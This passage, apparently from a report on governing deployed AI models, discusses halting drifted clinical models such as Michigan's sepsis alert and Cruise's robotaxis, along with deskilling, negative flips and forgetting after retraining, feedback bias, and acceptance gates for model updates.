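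Singh's committee decided to stop using the model. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a letter to a medical journal by Finlayson, Subbaswamy, Singh and colleagues, explains why. They write that the pandemic had changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis and that the alerts were spurious. A fever that used to suggest a bacterial infection could now mean COVID-19.

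Singh also took part in a later count of the model's alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, which Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) published as *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. They applied Michigan's threshold of 6 everywhere and lined up the hospitals by the date of their first COVID-19 case:

| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
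| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Part of the rise in the last row came from cancelled operations, which left fewer of the healthier patients in the hospitals. But even if none of the absent patients would have triggered an alert, the rate would have risen only to 14% (953 alerts among 6,634 patients). The rest of the rise must have come from patients who were sicker than before, or whose COVID-19 produced readings like those of sepsis. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so their count can't show how many of the extra alerts were false.

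The halt was defensible either way. An alert is useful only if staff have time to answer it, and hospitals already struggling with the pandemic were getting 43% more alerts a day. The researchers add that even accurate alerts might have triggered routines designed for bacterial sepsis, which may not suit a patient with COVID-19.

The committee could act within weeks because nurses had somewhere to take their complaints and the hospital could turn off the alerts itself. A rollback would have required an earlier version and probably the manufacturer's help. However, the two papers don't report what staff relied on after the halt, whether more cases of sepsis went unnoticed, or whether the hospital ever switched the alerts back on.

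### The suspension of Cruise's driverless cars

The best-known forced halt of an AI system followed a single accident, not drift. On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

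On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars. The department judged the cars unsafe for the public and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless service in every city, and in November it recalled 950 cars to fix their software.

The department set no end date and said it would restore the permits only once Cruise had met its requirements. This put the burden of proof on the company, as advocates of a halt want. Passengers lost fairly little from the halt because they could take an ordinary taxi. But it was ruinous for Cruise, which had still not resumed driverless rides for the public when General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

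Pulling over caused some of the worst harm here, though it is normally a safe way for a car to stop. The "safe state" that Article 14 calls for therefore depends on the situation. Switching off a sepsis alert can be unsafe, because a nurse who doesn't know it is off may take its silence as a sign that a patient is well. The hospitals would have to tell every ward before they switched it off.

### Partial halts

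California stopped only the use of Cruise's cars that it considered dangerous, and let the company keep its permit for testing with a safety driver. Hospitals and lenders can also stop some uses of a model and keep others.

One option is to stop using the model only at some sites. In the 24-hospital study, the share of patients with an alert generally rose at the larger hospitals, while the change varied among the smaller ones. Switching off the alert everywhere might have removed it from hospitals where little had changed.

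Another option is to exclude the patients whom the drift affects, which a hospital can do only if it can identify them in time. Michigan could in principle have kept the alert for patients without COVID-19, but that would have required quick, reliable tests, which were scarce in the spring of 2020.

A lender could divide cases by the harm an error would do. It might let its model keep approving small loans but send large loans and all refusals to a loan officer. The model would then make fewer serious mistakes, although the officers would need time for the extra work.

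The operator can also keep showing the model's advice but stop it from triggering automatic actions. For example, a sepsis score could stay in the patient's record without paging a nurse. This protects patients less than it seems to, because people tend to follow advice they can see. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how doctors perform with AI, describes experiments in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were wrong. Bad advice misled even doctors who had been taught about AI's weaknesses. If the operator no longer trusts the scores, it would do better to hide them.

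Hospitals can stop the alert from affecting any patient's care and still measure how the model performs by running it silently, with its scores hidden, as they might to test a new version.

### The people and rules that take over

After a halt, patients and borrowers depend on the fallback, which may not be ready. Suppose a lender's model decides 2,000 applications a day and the lender has 20 loan officers who can each handle 15. If the lender stopped the model completely, the officers would decide 300 applications a day and leave 1,700 waiting. Such backlogs may be one reason there seems to be no public account of a lender pausing automated decisions because its model had drifted.

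The people who take over from the model may also have lost some of their skill. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Catherine Menon, a computer scientist at the University of Hertfordshire, warned that health professionals used to AI may do worse than they originally did if it suddenly becomes unavailable. She was thinking of cyberattacks, but halting the model has the same effect.

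She was responding to *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), which studied doctors at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done on AI-free days in the three months after.

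Before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The drop in detection may have causes other than lost skill. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that the heavier workload could have lowered detection, and doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience would lose their skill in three months. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence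 in Colonoscopy*, points out that the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find.

The results with AI are also puzzling, because randomised trials have generally found that such systems raise detection. On AI days, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than without AI a few months earlier, although the adjusted difference was not statistically significant. Something that affected days both with and without AI, such as workload, may therefore have lowered detection. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that some trials exaggerate the benefit of AI, because they compare it with doctors whose unaided performance has already declined.

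A Norwegian trial came closer to a real halt because it took the AI away altogether. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted patients with at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
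|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI. The researchers think that any loss of skill may fade once doctors work without it all the time, whereas the Polish doctors were still alternating between working with and without it. The result is reassuring but not conclusive, because the range of uncertainty for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The less experienced doctors averaged more than a year of extra practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

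The two studies don't establish how large the risk is, and both concern a single visual task. Loan officers who haven't judged an application by hand for years might lose more skill than doctors who alternated between days with and without AI, but nobody seems to have measured this.

An operator can test how well its staff work without the model before it has to stop using it. In a letter responding to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) advise hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately and to schedule regular work or simulation with the AI off. The hospital could turn off the sepsis alert on a few wards for one week each quarter, with extra staff on hand. Nurses would stay used to working without the alert, and the hospital would learn how many cases they find without it.

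### Harm from stopping

Halting even a badly performing model also hurts people. The sepsis alert still catches 350 cases a month after drift. Staff would have noticed many of those patients without it, but not all of them in time.

Researchers at Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on records from 2018 and 2019, before the pandemic. Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* reports that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, rarely found any that staff had not flagged and often raised false alarms. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's reply that the model would likely have identified 183 patients in those records who might otherwise have been missed. The records covered almost 40,000 hospital stays, so that is about one patient in every 200.

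Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* mentions other research, with 11,500 patients, that linked Epic's system to a 4% reduction in deaths from sepsis. The link doesn't prove that the alerts prevented those deaths, since hospitals often improve their sepsis care in other ways when they install an alert. When Michigan switched the model off, it gave up some benefit if the alerts did reduce deaths, but lost little if the critics were right that the model had been weak even before drift.

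Those who favour a halt can reply that the harm from stopping the model is at least familiar. Nurses and doctors missed cases of sepsis long before hospitals had alerts, and hospitals have training, second opinions and complaints procedures to deal with such mistakes. Different clinicians also tend to miss different patients, whereas a drifted model makes the same mistake about every patient with the same readings, on every ward, until somebody notices.

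This is a good reply for a model that is new or that staff use only some of the time. It is weaker for one that has been running for years, because some nurses will never have worked without it and nobody knows how many cases they would miss. The familiar harm of working without the model can also be greater than the harm of using it after drift. If nurses working alone would catch only 250 of the 500 monthly cases, patients would be better off with the drifted alert, even if its lapsed approval made the hospitals uncomfortable.

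### Conditions for a restart

When an operator stops the model, it should decide what would justify a restart, before pressure builds to switch it back on. It should also set a review date, so that the halt doesn't become permanent just because nobody wants to take responsibility for ending it.

The operator should first be able to explain what went wrong. Finlayson and colleagues advise that the response to an unexpected event should depend on its cause, including whether to deactivate or retrain the model. If a faulty data feed caused the problem, the hospitals could restart the old alert once they had repaired the feed and checked its output. If a temporary surge of unusual patients caused it, they could wait for the surge to pass. A lasting change in patients or practice would call for a correction or a retrained model. If nobody can find the cause, the hospitals should ask for stronger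 evidence that the alert works now.

Silent running is the best way to get that evidence. The hospitals could judge the alert about six weeks after stopping it, which allows for a month of silent running and the usual wait for diagnoses. The results would also be easier to interpret than ordinary monitoring data, because a silent alert doesn't affect patients' treatment.

The same month would show how well staff manage without the alert. Suppose they recognise 380 of the 500 cases in time, while the silent alert flags 350, including 300 of those 380. The alert would have flagged 50 cases that staff missed. That figure is more relevant to a restart than whether the alert has regained its original sensitivity of 80%, and the hospitals can weigh it against the false alarms that nurses would have to answer.

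Somebody other than the team that repaired the model should approve the restart. In Michigan the obvious choice would be the committee that ordered the halt, while a lender could use its model validators. The hospitals could then switch the alert on in a few wards, after setting the threshold for stopping it again. If silent running shows that the alert finds hardly any cases that staff miss, the hospitals should retire it, even if it performs as well as it did when they approved it.

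## How often retraining breaks what used to work

Supporters of retraining and supporters of smaller corrections disagree about how often a retrained model gets wrong the cases that the current model gets right. If these errors are rare, the operator of a drifted model loses little by retraining early, but if they are common, the retrained model's unreviewed behaviour is a real drawback even when the model is better overall.

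### Negative flips

Suppose the hospitals retrain the drifted sepsis alert on recent admissions, and it then catches 410 of the month's 500 cases instead of 350. It gains 90 cases that the drifted alert missed and loses 30 that the drifted alert caught:

| | Retrained alert catches | Retrained alert misses |
|---|---|---|
| Drifted alert caught (350) | 320 | 30 |
| Drifted alert missed (150) | 90 | 60 |

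The 30 lost cases are negative flips, and dividing them by the 500 cases tested gives a negative flip rate of 6%. The retrained alert misses 90 cases, so a third of its misses are new, which the improved total does not show. The hospitals could also count negative flips among patients without sepsis, where each one is a new false alarm.

A hospital could reasonably accept this exchange, because 60 more patients a month trigger an alert and the 30 who lose one have no better claim to it than the 90 who gain one. But nurses learn where an alert is reliable. If it has always caught sepsis after bowel surgery, they may watch those patients less closely, so starting to miss them could do more harm than missing patients the nurses already check. Thirty unrelated misses are a tradeoff for a better alert, but 30 on one ward suggest a fault that the developers could fix.

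*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) introduced the negative flip rate in image recognition. It compared two copies of one neural network that differed only in their random starting weights. Both labelled 78.3% of the test images correctly, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the images, which implies a negative flip rate of about 5%. Retraining can therefore cause errors on cases the old model got right, even if neither the data nor the world has changed.

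Focal distillation reduces negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. It adds to the usual training penalty for wrong answers a second penalty for departing from the old model's output, which counts six times as much on images the old model got right. The new model therefore stays close to the old one where the old one was correct and has more freedom elsewhere. In a test on 1,000 categories of photograph, this cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the overall error rate rose from 30.29% to 30.47%. For every 10,000 images, that is about 400 fewer negative flips and 18 more errors. Averaging 16 networks reduced the negative flip rate further, to 1.70%, but required about 15 times as many parameters, and the old version had to be an average of 16 networks too.

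### Flips in clinical models

Clinical models show the same instability. In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) refitted several models 100 times each and compared the risks each version predicted for the same people. Overall accuracy hardly changed. In simulated data with 500 people in each training set, predictions for someone whose true risk was about 45% could span 26 percentage points with a simple regression and 49 points with a neural network. With 5,000 people, the spreads shrank to 8 and 15 points.

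Most of this variation came from drawing a different training set each time. When Miller and Blume trained on the same 500 people and changed only the random seed, the neural network's predictions still varied by 14 points. A regression fitted by a method with no random steps did not vary.

Fewer decisions changed than these spreads suggest, because a new score changes a decision only if it crosses the threshold. In records of heart-attack patients, where the threshold was a 7% risk of death, much of the neural network's variation was among high-risk patients whom it would usually have flagged anyway. A refit is therefore less risky for a hospital with a simple regression and plenty of data than for one with a neural network and little data.

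Developers who check only the cases on which the old model was unsure can miss flips. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) points out that even confident, correct predictions can flip, and *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that low confidence did not fully explain the flips between versions of a language model. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024) suggests a more useful check, which is to build a set of models that perform almost equally well and count how often they disagree. This gives an idea of how many predictions an update might change.

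The most detailed clinical results come from two emergency departments. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, used 78,475 visits to one department to predict which patients the hospital would admit. They trained a model on a small group of patients and retrained it on a larger one. They then paired each admitted patient with one who was not admitted and checked whether each version of the model gave the admitted patient the higher score.

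Ordinary retraining broke 3% to 4% of the pairs that the original model had ordered correctly and fixed 11% to 12% of those it had ordered wrongly. The model's overall ranking barely improved, because there were far more correct pairs to break than wrong ones to fix. If the original model ordered about 76% of pairs correctly, as the results imply, retraining caused roughly 25 new errors per 1,000 pairs and corrected 28, so about one pair in 20 changed order.

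Siddappa and colleagues also tested an update that added laboratory results to the model's inputs. Three hours after arrival, 83% of patients had such results. Each model flagged the 20% of visits with the highest scores:

| Admitted patients flagged (%) | Retrained, same inputs | Laboratory results added | Laboratory results added, two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.9 | 38.4 | 38.1 |
| With laboratory results | 37.5 | 41.6 | 39.8 |
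| Without laboratory results | 18.8 | 4.2 | 18.7 |

The update flagged more of the admitted patients but nearly stopped flagging those who had not had a blood test. Doctors tend to test sicker patients first, so the model learned that an untested patient is probably at lower risk. That is true on average, and the update's predictions for untested patients were better calibrated than before. But the update was no better at identifying which untested patients were seriously ill, and tested patients moved ahead of untested ones on the list. The same thing happened at the second hospital, where the share of untested admitted patients flagged fell from 22.6% to 4.9%.

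Siddappa and colleagues set a separate threshold for untested patients to preserve the share of the list these patients had under ordinary retraining. This restored almost all the lost alerts with very little downside, although at the first hospital it flagged 11.7% of untested Black patients who were admitted, compared with 14.2% under ordinary retraining. The study used past records and one score per visit. In practice, a doctor might order a blood test an hour later, and a new score would include the result, so the harm may be smaller than the table suggests.

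### Forgetting

A retrained model can also lose an ability because its new training data include few cases that require it. Each weight in a model affects the scores of many patients. Suppose the hospitals update the sepsis alert using a few weeks of admissions in which most feverish patients have a viral infection. Training lowers the weight on fever, which reduces false alarms among those patients. But a patient with bacterial sepsis whose main symptom is fever now scores too low to trigger the alert. This happens even though bacterial sepsis has not changed, because the new data contained too few cases of it to keep the weight high. Researchers call this forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when the loss is severe.

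In *Regulating AI Adaptation*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained models to detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) on chest X-rays from one of three US hospitals. They then continued training each model on 5,000 images from one of the other hospitals and tested it at both. On average, AUROC rose by 0.075 at the new hospital and fell by 0.176 at the original one. The most lopsided result came from a model trained first on Stanford's images and then on images from the National Institutes of Health. Its AUROC rose from 0.823 to 0.835 on the NIH images and fell from 0.853 to 0.632 on Stanford's.

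This is close to a worst case, because Wu and colleagues continued training on the new images alone and did nothing to prevent forgetting. A hospital that uses the model only for its own patients might not mind if it performs worse elsewhere. Forgetting would matter a great deal to a manufacturer that sells one model to many hospitals, or to a hospital whose old conditions might return, as they did after the pandemic.

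### Ways to limit forgetting

Developers can limit forgetting by rehearsal, which mixes stored older cases into the new training data. The sepsis alert would then be trained on bacterial infections as well as viral ones. Rehearsal requires someone to keep the old patient records. King, Krueger and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Domain Incremental Continual Learning Benchmark for ICU Time Series Model Transportability* that privacy rules may prevent one hospital from passing records to another, and that a model can overfit to a small store of old cases if it is trained on them repeatedly.

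A second method, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for older cases. Training then minimises

error on new data + λ × Σ ½Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is a weight's old value, θᵢ is its new value, and Fᵢ estimates how much the old predictions depend on that weight. If fever was important for detecting bacterial sepsis, its weight has a large F, and changing it adds a large penalty. The developer chooses λ, the strength of the penalty. If λ is too small, retraining erases what the model learned before, and if it is too large, the model can't adapt to the drift.

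King and colleagues tested rehearsal and the penalty on intensive-care models that they trained at a large Boston hospital and then adapted to smaller hospitals in four US regions. Combining the two methods worked better than using either alone. Their version uses each stored case at most once to reduce overfitting.

*Navigating the Reality Gap* (2025) reports results for a system that transcribes clinical telephone calls. Adapting the system to the calls using the penalty alone raised its word error rate on an older set of recordings by 4.76 percentage points. When rehearsal was added, the increase was 2.55 points, and the error rate on the calls themselves was slightly higher, at 34.66% instead of 34.55%.

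Studies outside medicine also suggest that the penalty helps but is not enough. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Loke, Quadri and colleagues, 2025) repeated earlier experiments on images of handwritten digits and found that the penalty greatly reduced forgetting but slightly slowed the learning of new tasks. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained software agents to control physical systems. There, the penalty reduced forgetting but did not end it, and adjusting its strength made little difference.

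A third method is to average the old and new weights:

combined weight = α × old weight + (1 − α) × new weight

If the sepsis alert's weight on fever was 1.0 and retraining lowered it to 0.6, an α of 0.25 would bring it back up to 0.7. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023) tested this method on models that sort short texts into categories, in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*. The method cut negative flips by up to two-thirds while keeping the new model's accuracy. It needs no extra computing resources when the model is running, but raising α eventually loses the improvement gained from retraining. Developers also have to start the new model from the old one's weights, so the method does not suit a complete redesign.

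Schumann and colleagues trained on the old and new data together, which largely prevents forgetting, but the new model still got some cases wrong that the old model had gotten right (negative flips). Keeping the old records therefore helps but doesn't prevent every negative flip. According to *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023), eliminating them all is infeasible even with small datasets.

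Training an update to preserve what the original model got right can limit how many of the original's errors it fixes. In the emergency-department study, Siddappa and colleagues tested a training method that rewards an update for keeping the pairs that the original model ordered correctly. The method reduced flips among untested patients, but it fixed only about 6% of the pairs that the original model had ordered wrongly, compared with 14% for the plain update.

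### Evidence that retraining helps

The best evidence for retraining after drift comes from *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025), in which Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues studied 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They trained a model on records from 2010 to 2018 to predict whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. They then simulated its use from March 2019 to August 2020, a period that includes the first wave of COVID-19.

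A detector used the model's outputs, without outcome labels, to compare recent patients with earlier ones, and started an update when it found a significant shift. These updates worked better than updates on a fixed schedule and, during the pandemic, better than leaving the model unchanged. The best results came from a 120-day update interval, with each update using the previous 60 days of data.

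The size of the benefit is unclear. The paper reports an AUROC gain of 0.44. On the usual scale, where the maximum is 1, the unchanged model could have scored at most 0.56, little better than chance. If the figure is in percentage points, the gain was less than half a point, which few hospitals would notice. The researchers also compared many intervals, windows and thresholds and reported the best, so another hospital using their settings might gain less.

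The study also found signs of forgetting. With longer training, the updated models lost older patterns and overfit recent ones. In a separate test, a model did worse at academic hospitals the more community-hospital data the researchers used to adapt it. The researchers did not report negative flips, so an update that improved average performance could still have missed patients whom the unchanged model would have caught.

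In this study, retraining on moderate amounts of recent data helped, whereas the quarterly refits of the lung-transplant model made its ranking worse. The amount of data in each update may partly explain the difference, but the models and kinds of drift also differed.

### When the model changes its own training data

Retraining can do harm for a different reason if staff have been acting on the model's predictions. A successful alert prevents some of the outcomes it predicts, and the hospital's records then make the patients look safer than they were. With invented figures, it works like this:

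1. Among 100 intensive-care patients with a certain pattern of readings, 30 would die under ordinary care.
2. The model flags all 100, and staff watch them more closely and save 10 of the 30.
3. The hospital's records now show 20 deaths among 100 patients with that pattern.
4. Developers retrain the model on those records, and it gives such patients a 20% risk of death.
5. The hospital sends alerts only for risks above 25%, so these patients no longer trigger one. Staff return to ordinary care, and 30 in 100 die again.

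The records are accurate, and 20% is the right estimate for patients who receive the extra care, but it is misleading as a guide to who should receive it. As the model saves more lives, its next training set becomes more misleading.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this feedback with records of 130,000 patients from two hospital systems. One of the researchers was Singh, whose committee switched off Michigan's sepsis alert. They divided the records into ten periods and trained a mortality model on one. To simulate staff using the model in the next period, they changed the recorded outcome from death to survival for some of the patients whose deaths it had correctly predicted. Then they retrained it on the altered records and set its threshold to catch 90% of deaths.

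In the mildest scenario, staff prevented only 5% of the deaths that the model predicted, but one retraining still cut its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged, from 0.44 to 0.27. This is a drop of 17 percentage points, or 39% in relative terms. Among 1,000 survivors, false alarms would rise from 560 to 730. For the version published in 2023, HealthDay (2023) reports losses of 9% to 39% after one retraining.

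The 39% figure probably overstates the usual effect, because it is the largest loss and comes from a period when the model was already doing badly. Specificity without feedback was 0.44 in that period, compared with an average of 0.60 across all periods. On average, preventing 5% of predicted deaths lowered specificity from 0.60 to 0.48, a relative loss of 20%.

The simulation also assumes that staff neglect some low-scoring patients, so 1% of those correctly predicted to survive die instead. To keep catching 90% of deaths, a retrained model then has to flag many more low-risk patients, which may explain part of the lost specificity. Vaid and colleagues write that retraining impairs the model even with little or no neglect.

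Neither of the two repairs tested fully restored specificity. One added an input recording whether staff had acted on an earlier prediction for the patient, and the other dropped patients for whom staff had done so from the training data. Dropping them removes the high-risk patients whom staff treated successfully, which leaves fewer examples of the people the model most needs to recognise.

Replacing the model doesn't remove its effects from the records either. In a second simulation, a hospital used one model to prevent acute kidney injury and then trained a new model to predict death. Some patients survived because staff had prevented an injury that would have led to their deaths. When the first model's alerts prevented half of the injuries it predicted, the new model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54, even though the new model had never been used.

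These results don't contradict the Toronto study. The Toronto model was only a simulation, so it never influenced the care in its own training data, and the gain came from adapting to changes in the patients. Vaid and colleagues mainly measured the effect of that influence. When they shuffled the dates of admission to remove changes over time, their results hardly changed. A hospital that retrains a model in use would face both effects, so retraining might repair the drift and add a new bias at the same time. Vaid and colleagues accept that never updating a model can also make it worse.

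### Retraining credit models

Lenders have a related problem because they can't see whether the applicants they refuse would have repaid. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) explains that this biases both the training and the evaluation of credit models. If a model refuses nearly everyone with irregular income, its successor will learn about such applicants only from the unusual few who were accepted. Lenders can guess how refused applicants would have behaved, but if the guesses come from the old model, the new one may inherit its mistakes.

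Applicants also respond to decisions. If a lender tells refused applicants to pay down their credit cards, many may do so and reapply. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) shows that refitting the model on their data can move the line between approval and refusal. A low card balance might become a weaker predictor of repayment, and an applicant who followed the advice could be refused again.

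The direct evidence on retraining is favourable but limited. *PDx* (2025), which describes a system for continually updating credit models, reports that updating a car-loan model improved its performance by 3.1% and helped it catch 9.2% more bad loans. In the LendingClub audit, however, retraining added little. No one seems to have published a count of how many loan decisions reverse when a lender refits its model.

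A lender could produce part of that count in an afternoon by scoring last month's applicants with both versions. Suppose that out of 10,000 applicants, the refit would refuse 300 whom the current model approved and approve 400 whom the current model refused. The lender would know immediately that 700 decisions had changed, but it might need a year or more to learn which of the 300 were good borrowers. It would never learn whether the 400 would have repaid, because it did not lend to them.

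### Devices already in use

Authorised AI medical devices are rarely retrained, so their history provides little evidence of retraining's effects. Wu and colleagues examined 416 AI devices in FDA records up to July 2023. Manufacturers reported at least one update for 101 of them, but retraining on new data for only six (1.4% of the 416). The most common change, in 55 devices, was a new prediction task, such as detecting fractures in an ankle as well as a wrist. Wu and colleagues suggest that manufacturers have more to gain commercially from new features than from improving the original model.

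The true number of retrained devices may be higher. For 22 devices, the manufacturer reported a change to the model without explaining it, often using phrases such as "additional algorithmic enhancements". The analysis identified updates only through new FDA authorisations, so it would have missed changes that did not need one. It also ended before PCCPs became common enough to affect its results.

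Even among the six reported cases, only three included any indication of how much data the manufacturer had used. A hospital could not tell whether one of these updates had caused negative flips just from being told that the manufacturer had used a larger database.

### Records that would settle the question

None of these clinical studies followed a model in daily use through a retraining and recorded what happened to the patients whose alerts changed. The flip rates also can't be combined into a general figure, because a wrongly labelled photograph, a pair of patients in the wrong order and a missed case of sepsis are different kinds of error, and the rate depends on the model, the threshold and the amount of data.

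Hospitals could close much of this gap by storing both versions' scores for every patient for a few months after an update, along with the alert that staff saw, what they did about it and the eventual diagnosis. For the 30 sepsis cases that the old alert caught and the retrained one missed, they could then see how many the nurses found anyway and how much later treatment began. They could also check whether the missed cases were concentrated in one group of patients. If surgical patients made up 10% of sepsis cases, about three of the 30 would be surgical by chance, so finding twelve would be a reason to investigate.

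The record of what staff did is also needed to measure feedback. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* quotes Vaid's recommendation that health systems promptly start tracking the people affected by predictions. Without that record, a developer can't tell a patient who was never in danger from one the alert helped save.

Tracking alone won't show what would have happened without the alert, because staff act on the patients they worry about most. The hospitals could learn more by introducing the retrained version to wards in random order and comparing patients' outcomes with those on wards still using the old one. A lender could approve a small random sample of applicants just below its cutoff and see whether they repaid. It would lose money on some of those loans, but it would learn about borrowers its model had been refusing without evidence.

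## Whether tests can catch a bad update before release

Retraining can cause new errors, so approving updates in advance is only as safe as the acceptance gate, the rule for deciding whether an updated model may replace the current one. Supporters of predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) trust the gate to stop bad updates without a regulator reviewing each one. Those who prefer rollback or smaller corrections doubt that tests on past data can catch them. The statistical part of this dispute has fairly clear answers, but the rest concerns failures that nobody thought to test for.

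### Why the best candidate looks better than it is

Developers usually try several versions of an update, with different training periods, settings and thresholds, and propose the one with the best score, which is partly due to luck.

Suppose developers build 20 retrained versions of the sepsis alert, none better than the drifted one. Each would catch 350 of 500 cases on average, but chance moves the count on any particular 500 cases by about 10 either way. If the versions' errors were unrelated, the luckiest version would catch about 369. Developers who reported the score they used to choose that version would promise 19 extra detections a month that would not occur. In practice, the exaggeration is smaller, though still present, because versions trained on similar data make many of the same errors.

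Statisticians call this selection bias, or the winner's curse. A single candidate fixed in advance has no such problem, because its measured gain is right on average. With several candidates,

average of the highest measured gain ≥ highest of the average measured gains

and the gap can widen as developers try more of them.

A release test can still let a bad update through if developers can keep submitting candidates. In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) simulated 100 candidates that were all slightly worse than the rules allowed. Each had at most a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. When the developer could release any candidate that passed, a bad one got through in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% error allowance among the 100 candidates cut this to 3.0%. Choosing one candidate on separate data and testing it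 once also kept the error rate within the 5% limit.

### The BRIDGE gate

Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, proposes a gate that needs only the labelled records a developer already has. In the main experiments it works like this:

1. The developer fits the models on 630 records and divides another 1,800 into three groups of 600.
2. The developer picks the best of 173 candidates on two of the groups and compares it with the current model on the third. Each group takes one turn as the judge, so the records that select a candidate never judge it.
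3. A computer draws 20,000 random resamples from the combined results and recalculates the gain each time. This method, the bootstrap, estimates how much the gain could vary by chance.
4. The gate accepts the update only if the fifth percentile of those gains, the value that 95% of them exceed, is above a margin of 0.005.
5. If the gate accepts, the developer chooses a candidate again using all 1,800 records and installs it.

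In the main clinical test, the margin is equivalent to detecting five more cases per 1,000 patients, after deducting for false alarms. An update with an average gain of 12 per 1,000 would pass if the fifth percentile of the gain were 7 and fail if it were 3.

Because of the last step, the installed version may differ from the versions tested at the gate. Sunaryono therefore scored each installed version on records that had not been used to choose it. If it scored no better than the current model on those records, the update counted as a "false improvement".

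The clinical evaluation covered 12 tasks from six sources, including mammograms, intensive-care admissions, a Mexican COVID-19 cohort and two US health surveys. Sunaryono ran each task 200 times with different random divisions of the data, which gave 2,400 decisions. The measure was net benefit, with one detected case worth four false alarms. The comparison included a simple rule that accepts any measured gain, and two ordinary holdouts that reserve part of the data to test the chosen update:

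| Rule | Updates accepted per 100 decisions | False improvements among them (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any measured gain | about 94 | 20.0 |
| Holdout, one third reserved | 41.1 | 0.0 |
| Holdout, half reserved | 46.0 | 0.0 |
| BRIDGE | 50.0 | 0.0 |

None of the updates accepted by BRIDGE (1,199 in total) or by the holdouts was a false improvement, probably mostly because both tested updates on data that hadn't been used to select them. BRIDGE has the advantage of accepting more updates from the same records.

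On 11 non-clinical and medical datasets not used to design it, the gate cut false improvements from 19.1% to 1.1%. The bootstrap alone cut them to 7.0%, the margin alone to 10.2% and the separation of data alone to 10.8%. Small gains were the least reliable. Across all the collections, 38% to 64% of updates with a measured gain of half a point or less were false improvements, compared with at most 4% of those with gains above two points. A hospital committee could use that finding without special software.

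### The limits of BRIDGE's results

The clinical result, a fall from 20% to zero, is weaker than it looks. All the simple rule's false improvements came from the two health surveys, and when Sunaryono treated the six sources as the units of analysis, the reduction was not statistically significant (p = 0.17). This was also a second attempt on the same tasks, because an earlier clinical run with a different measure had failed one of its preset conditions. With balanced accuracy, which weights sensitivity and specificity equally, hardly any updates were false improvements under either rule (0.3% and 0.4%).

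The updates were also easier to judge than a typical retraining. They changed the decision threshold or blended in other models, and none refitted the model on newer patients. The current model flagged patients at a predicted risk of 50%, although the chosen exchange rate implied a threshold of 20%, so some of the gain came from correcting a badly set threshold. The accepted updates raised the number of flagged patients from 98 to 386 per 1,000, adding 91 true cases and 197 false alarms. A ward might reasonably reject that trade-off even though the updates passed the gate.

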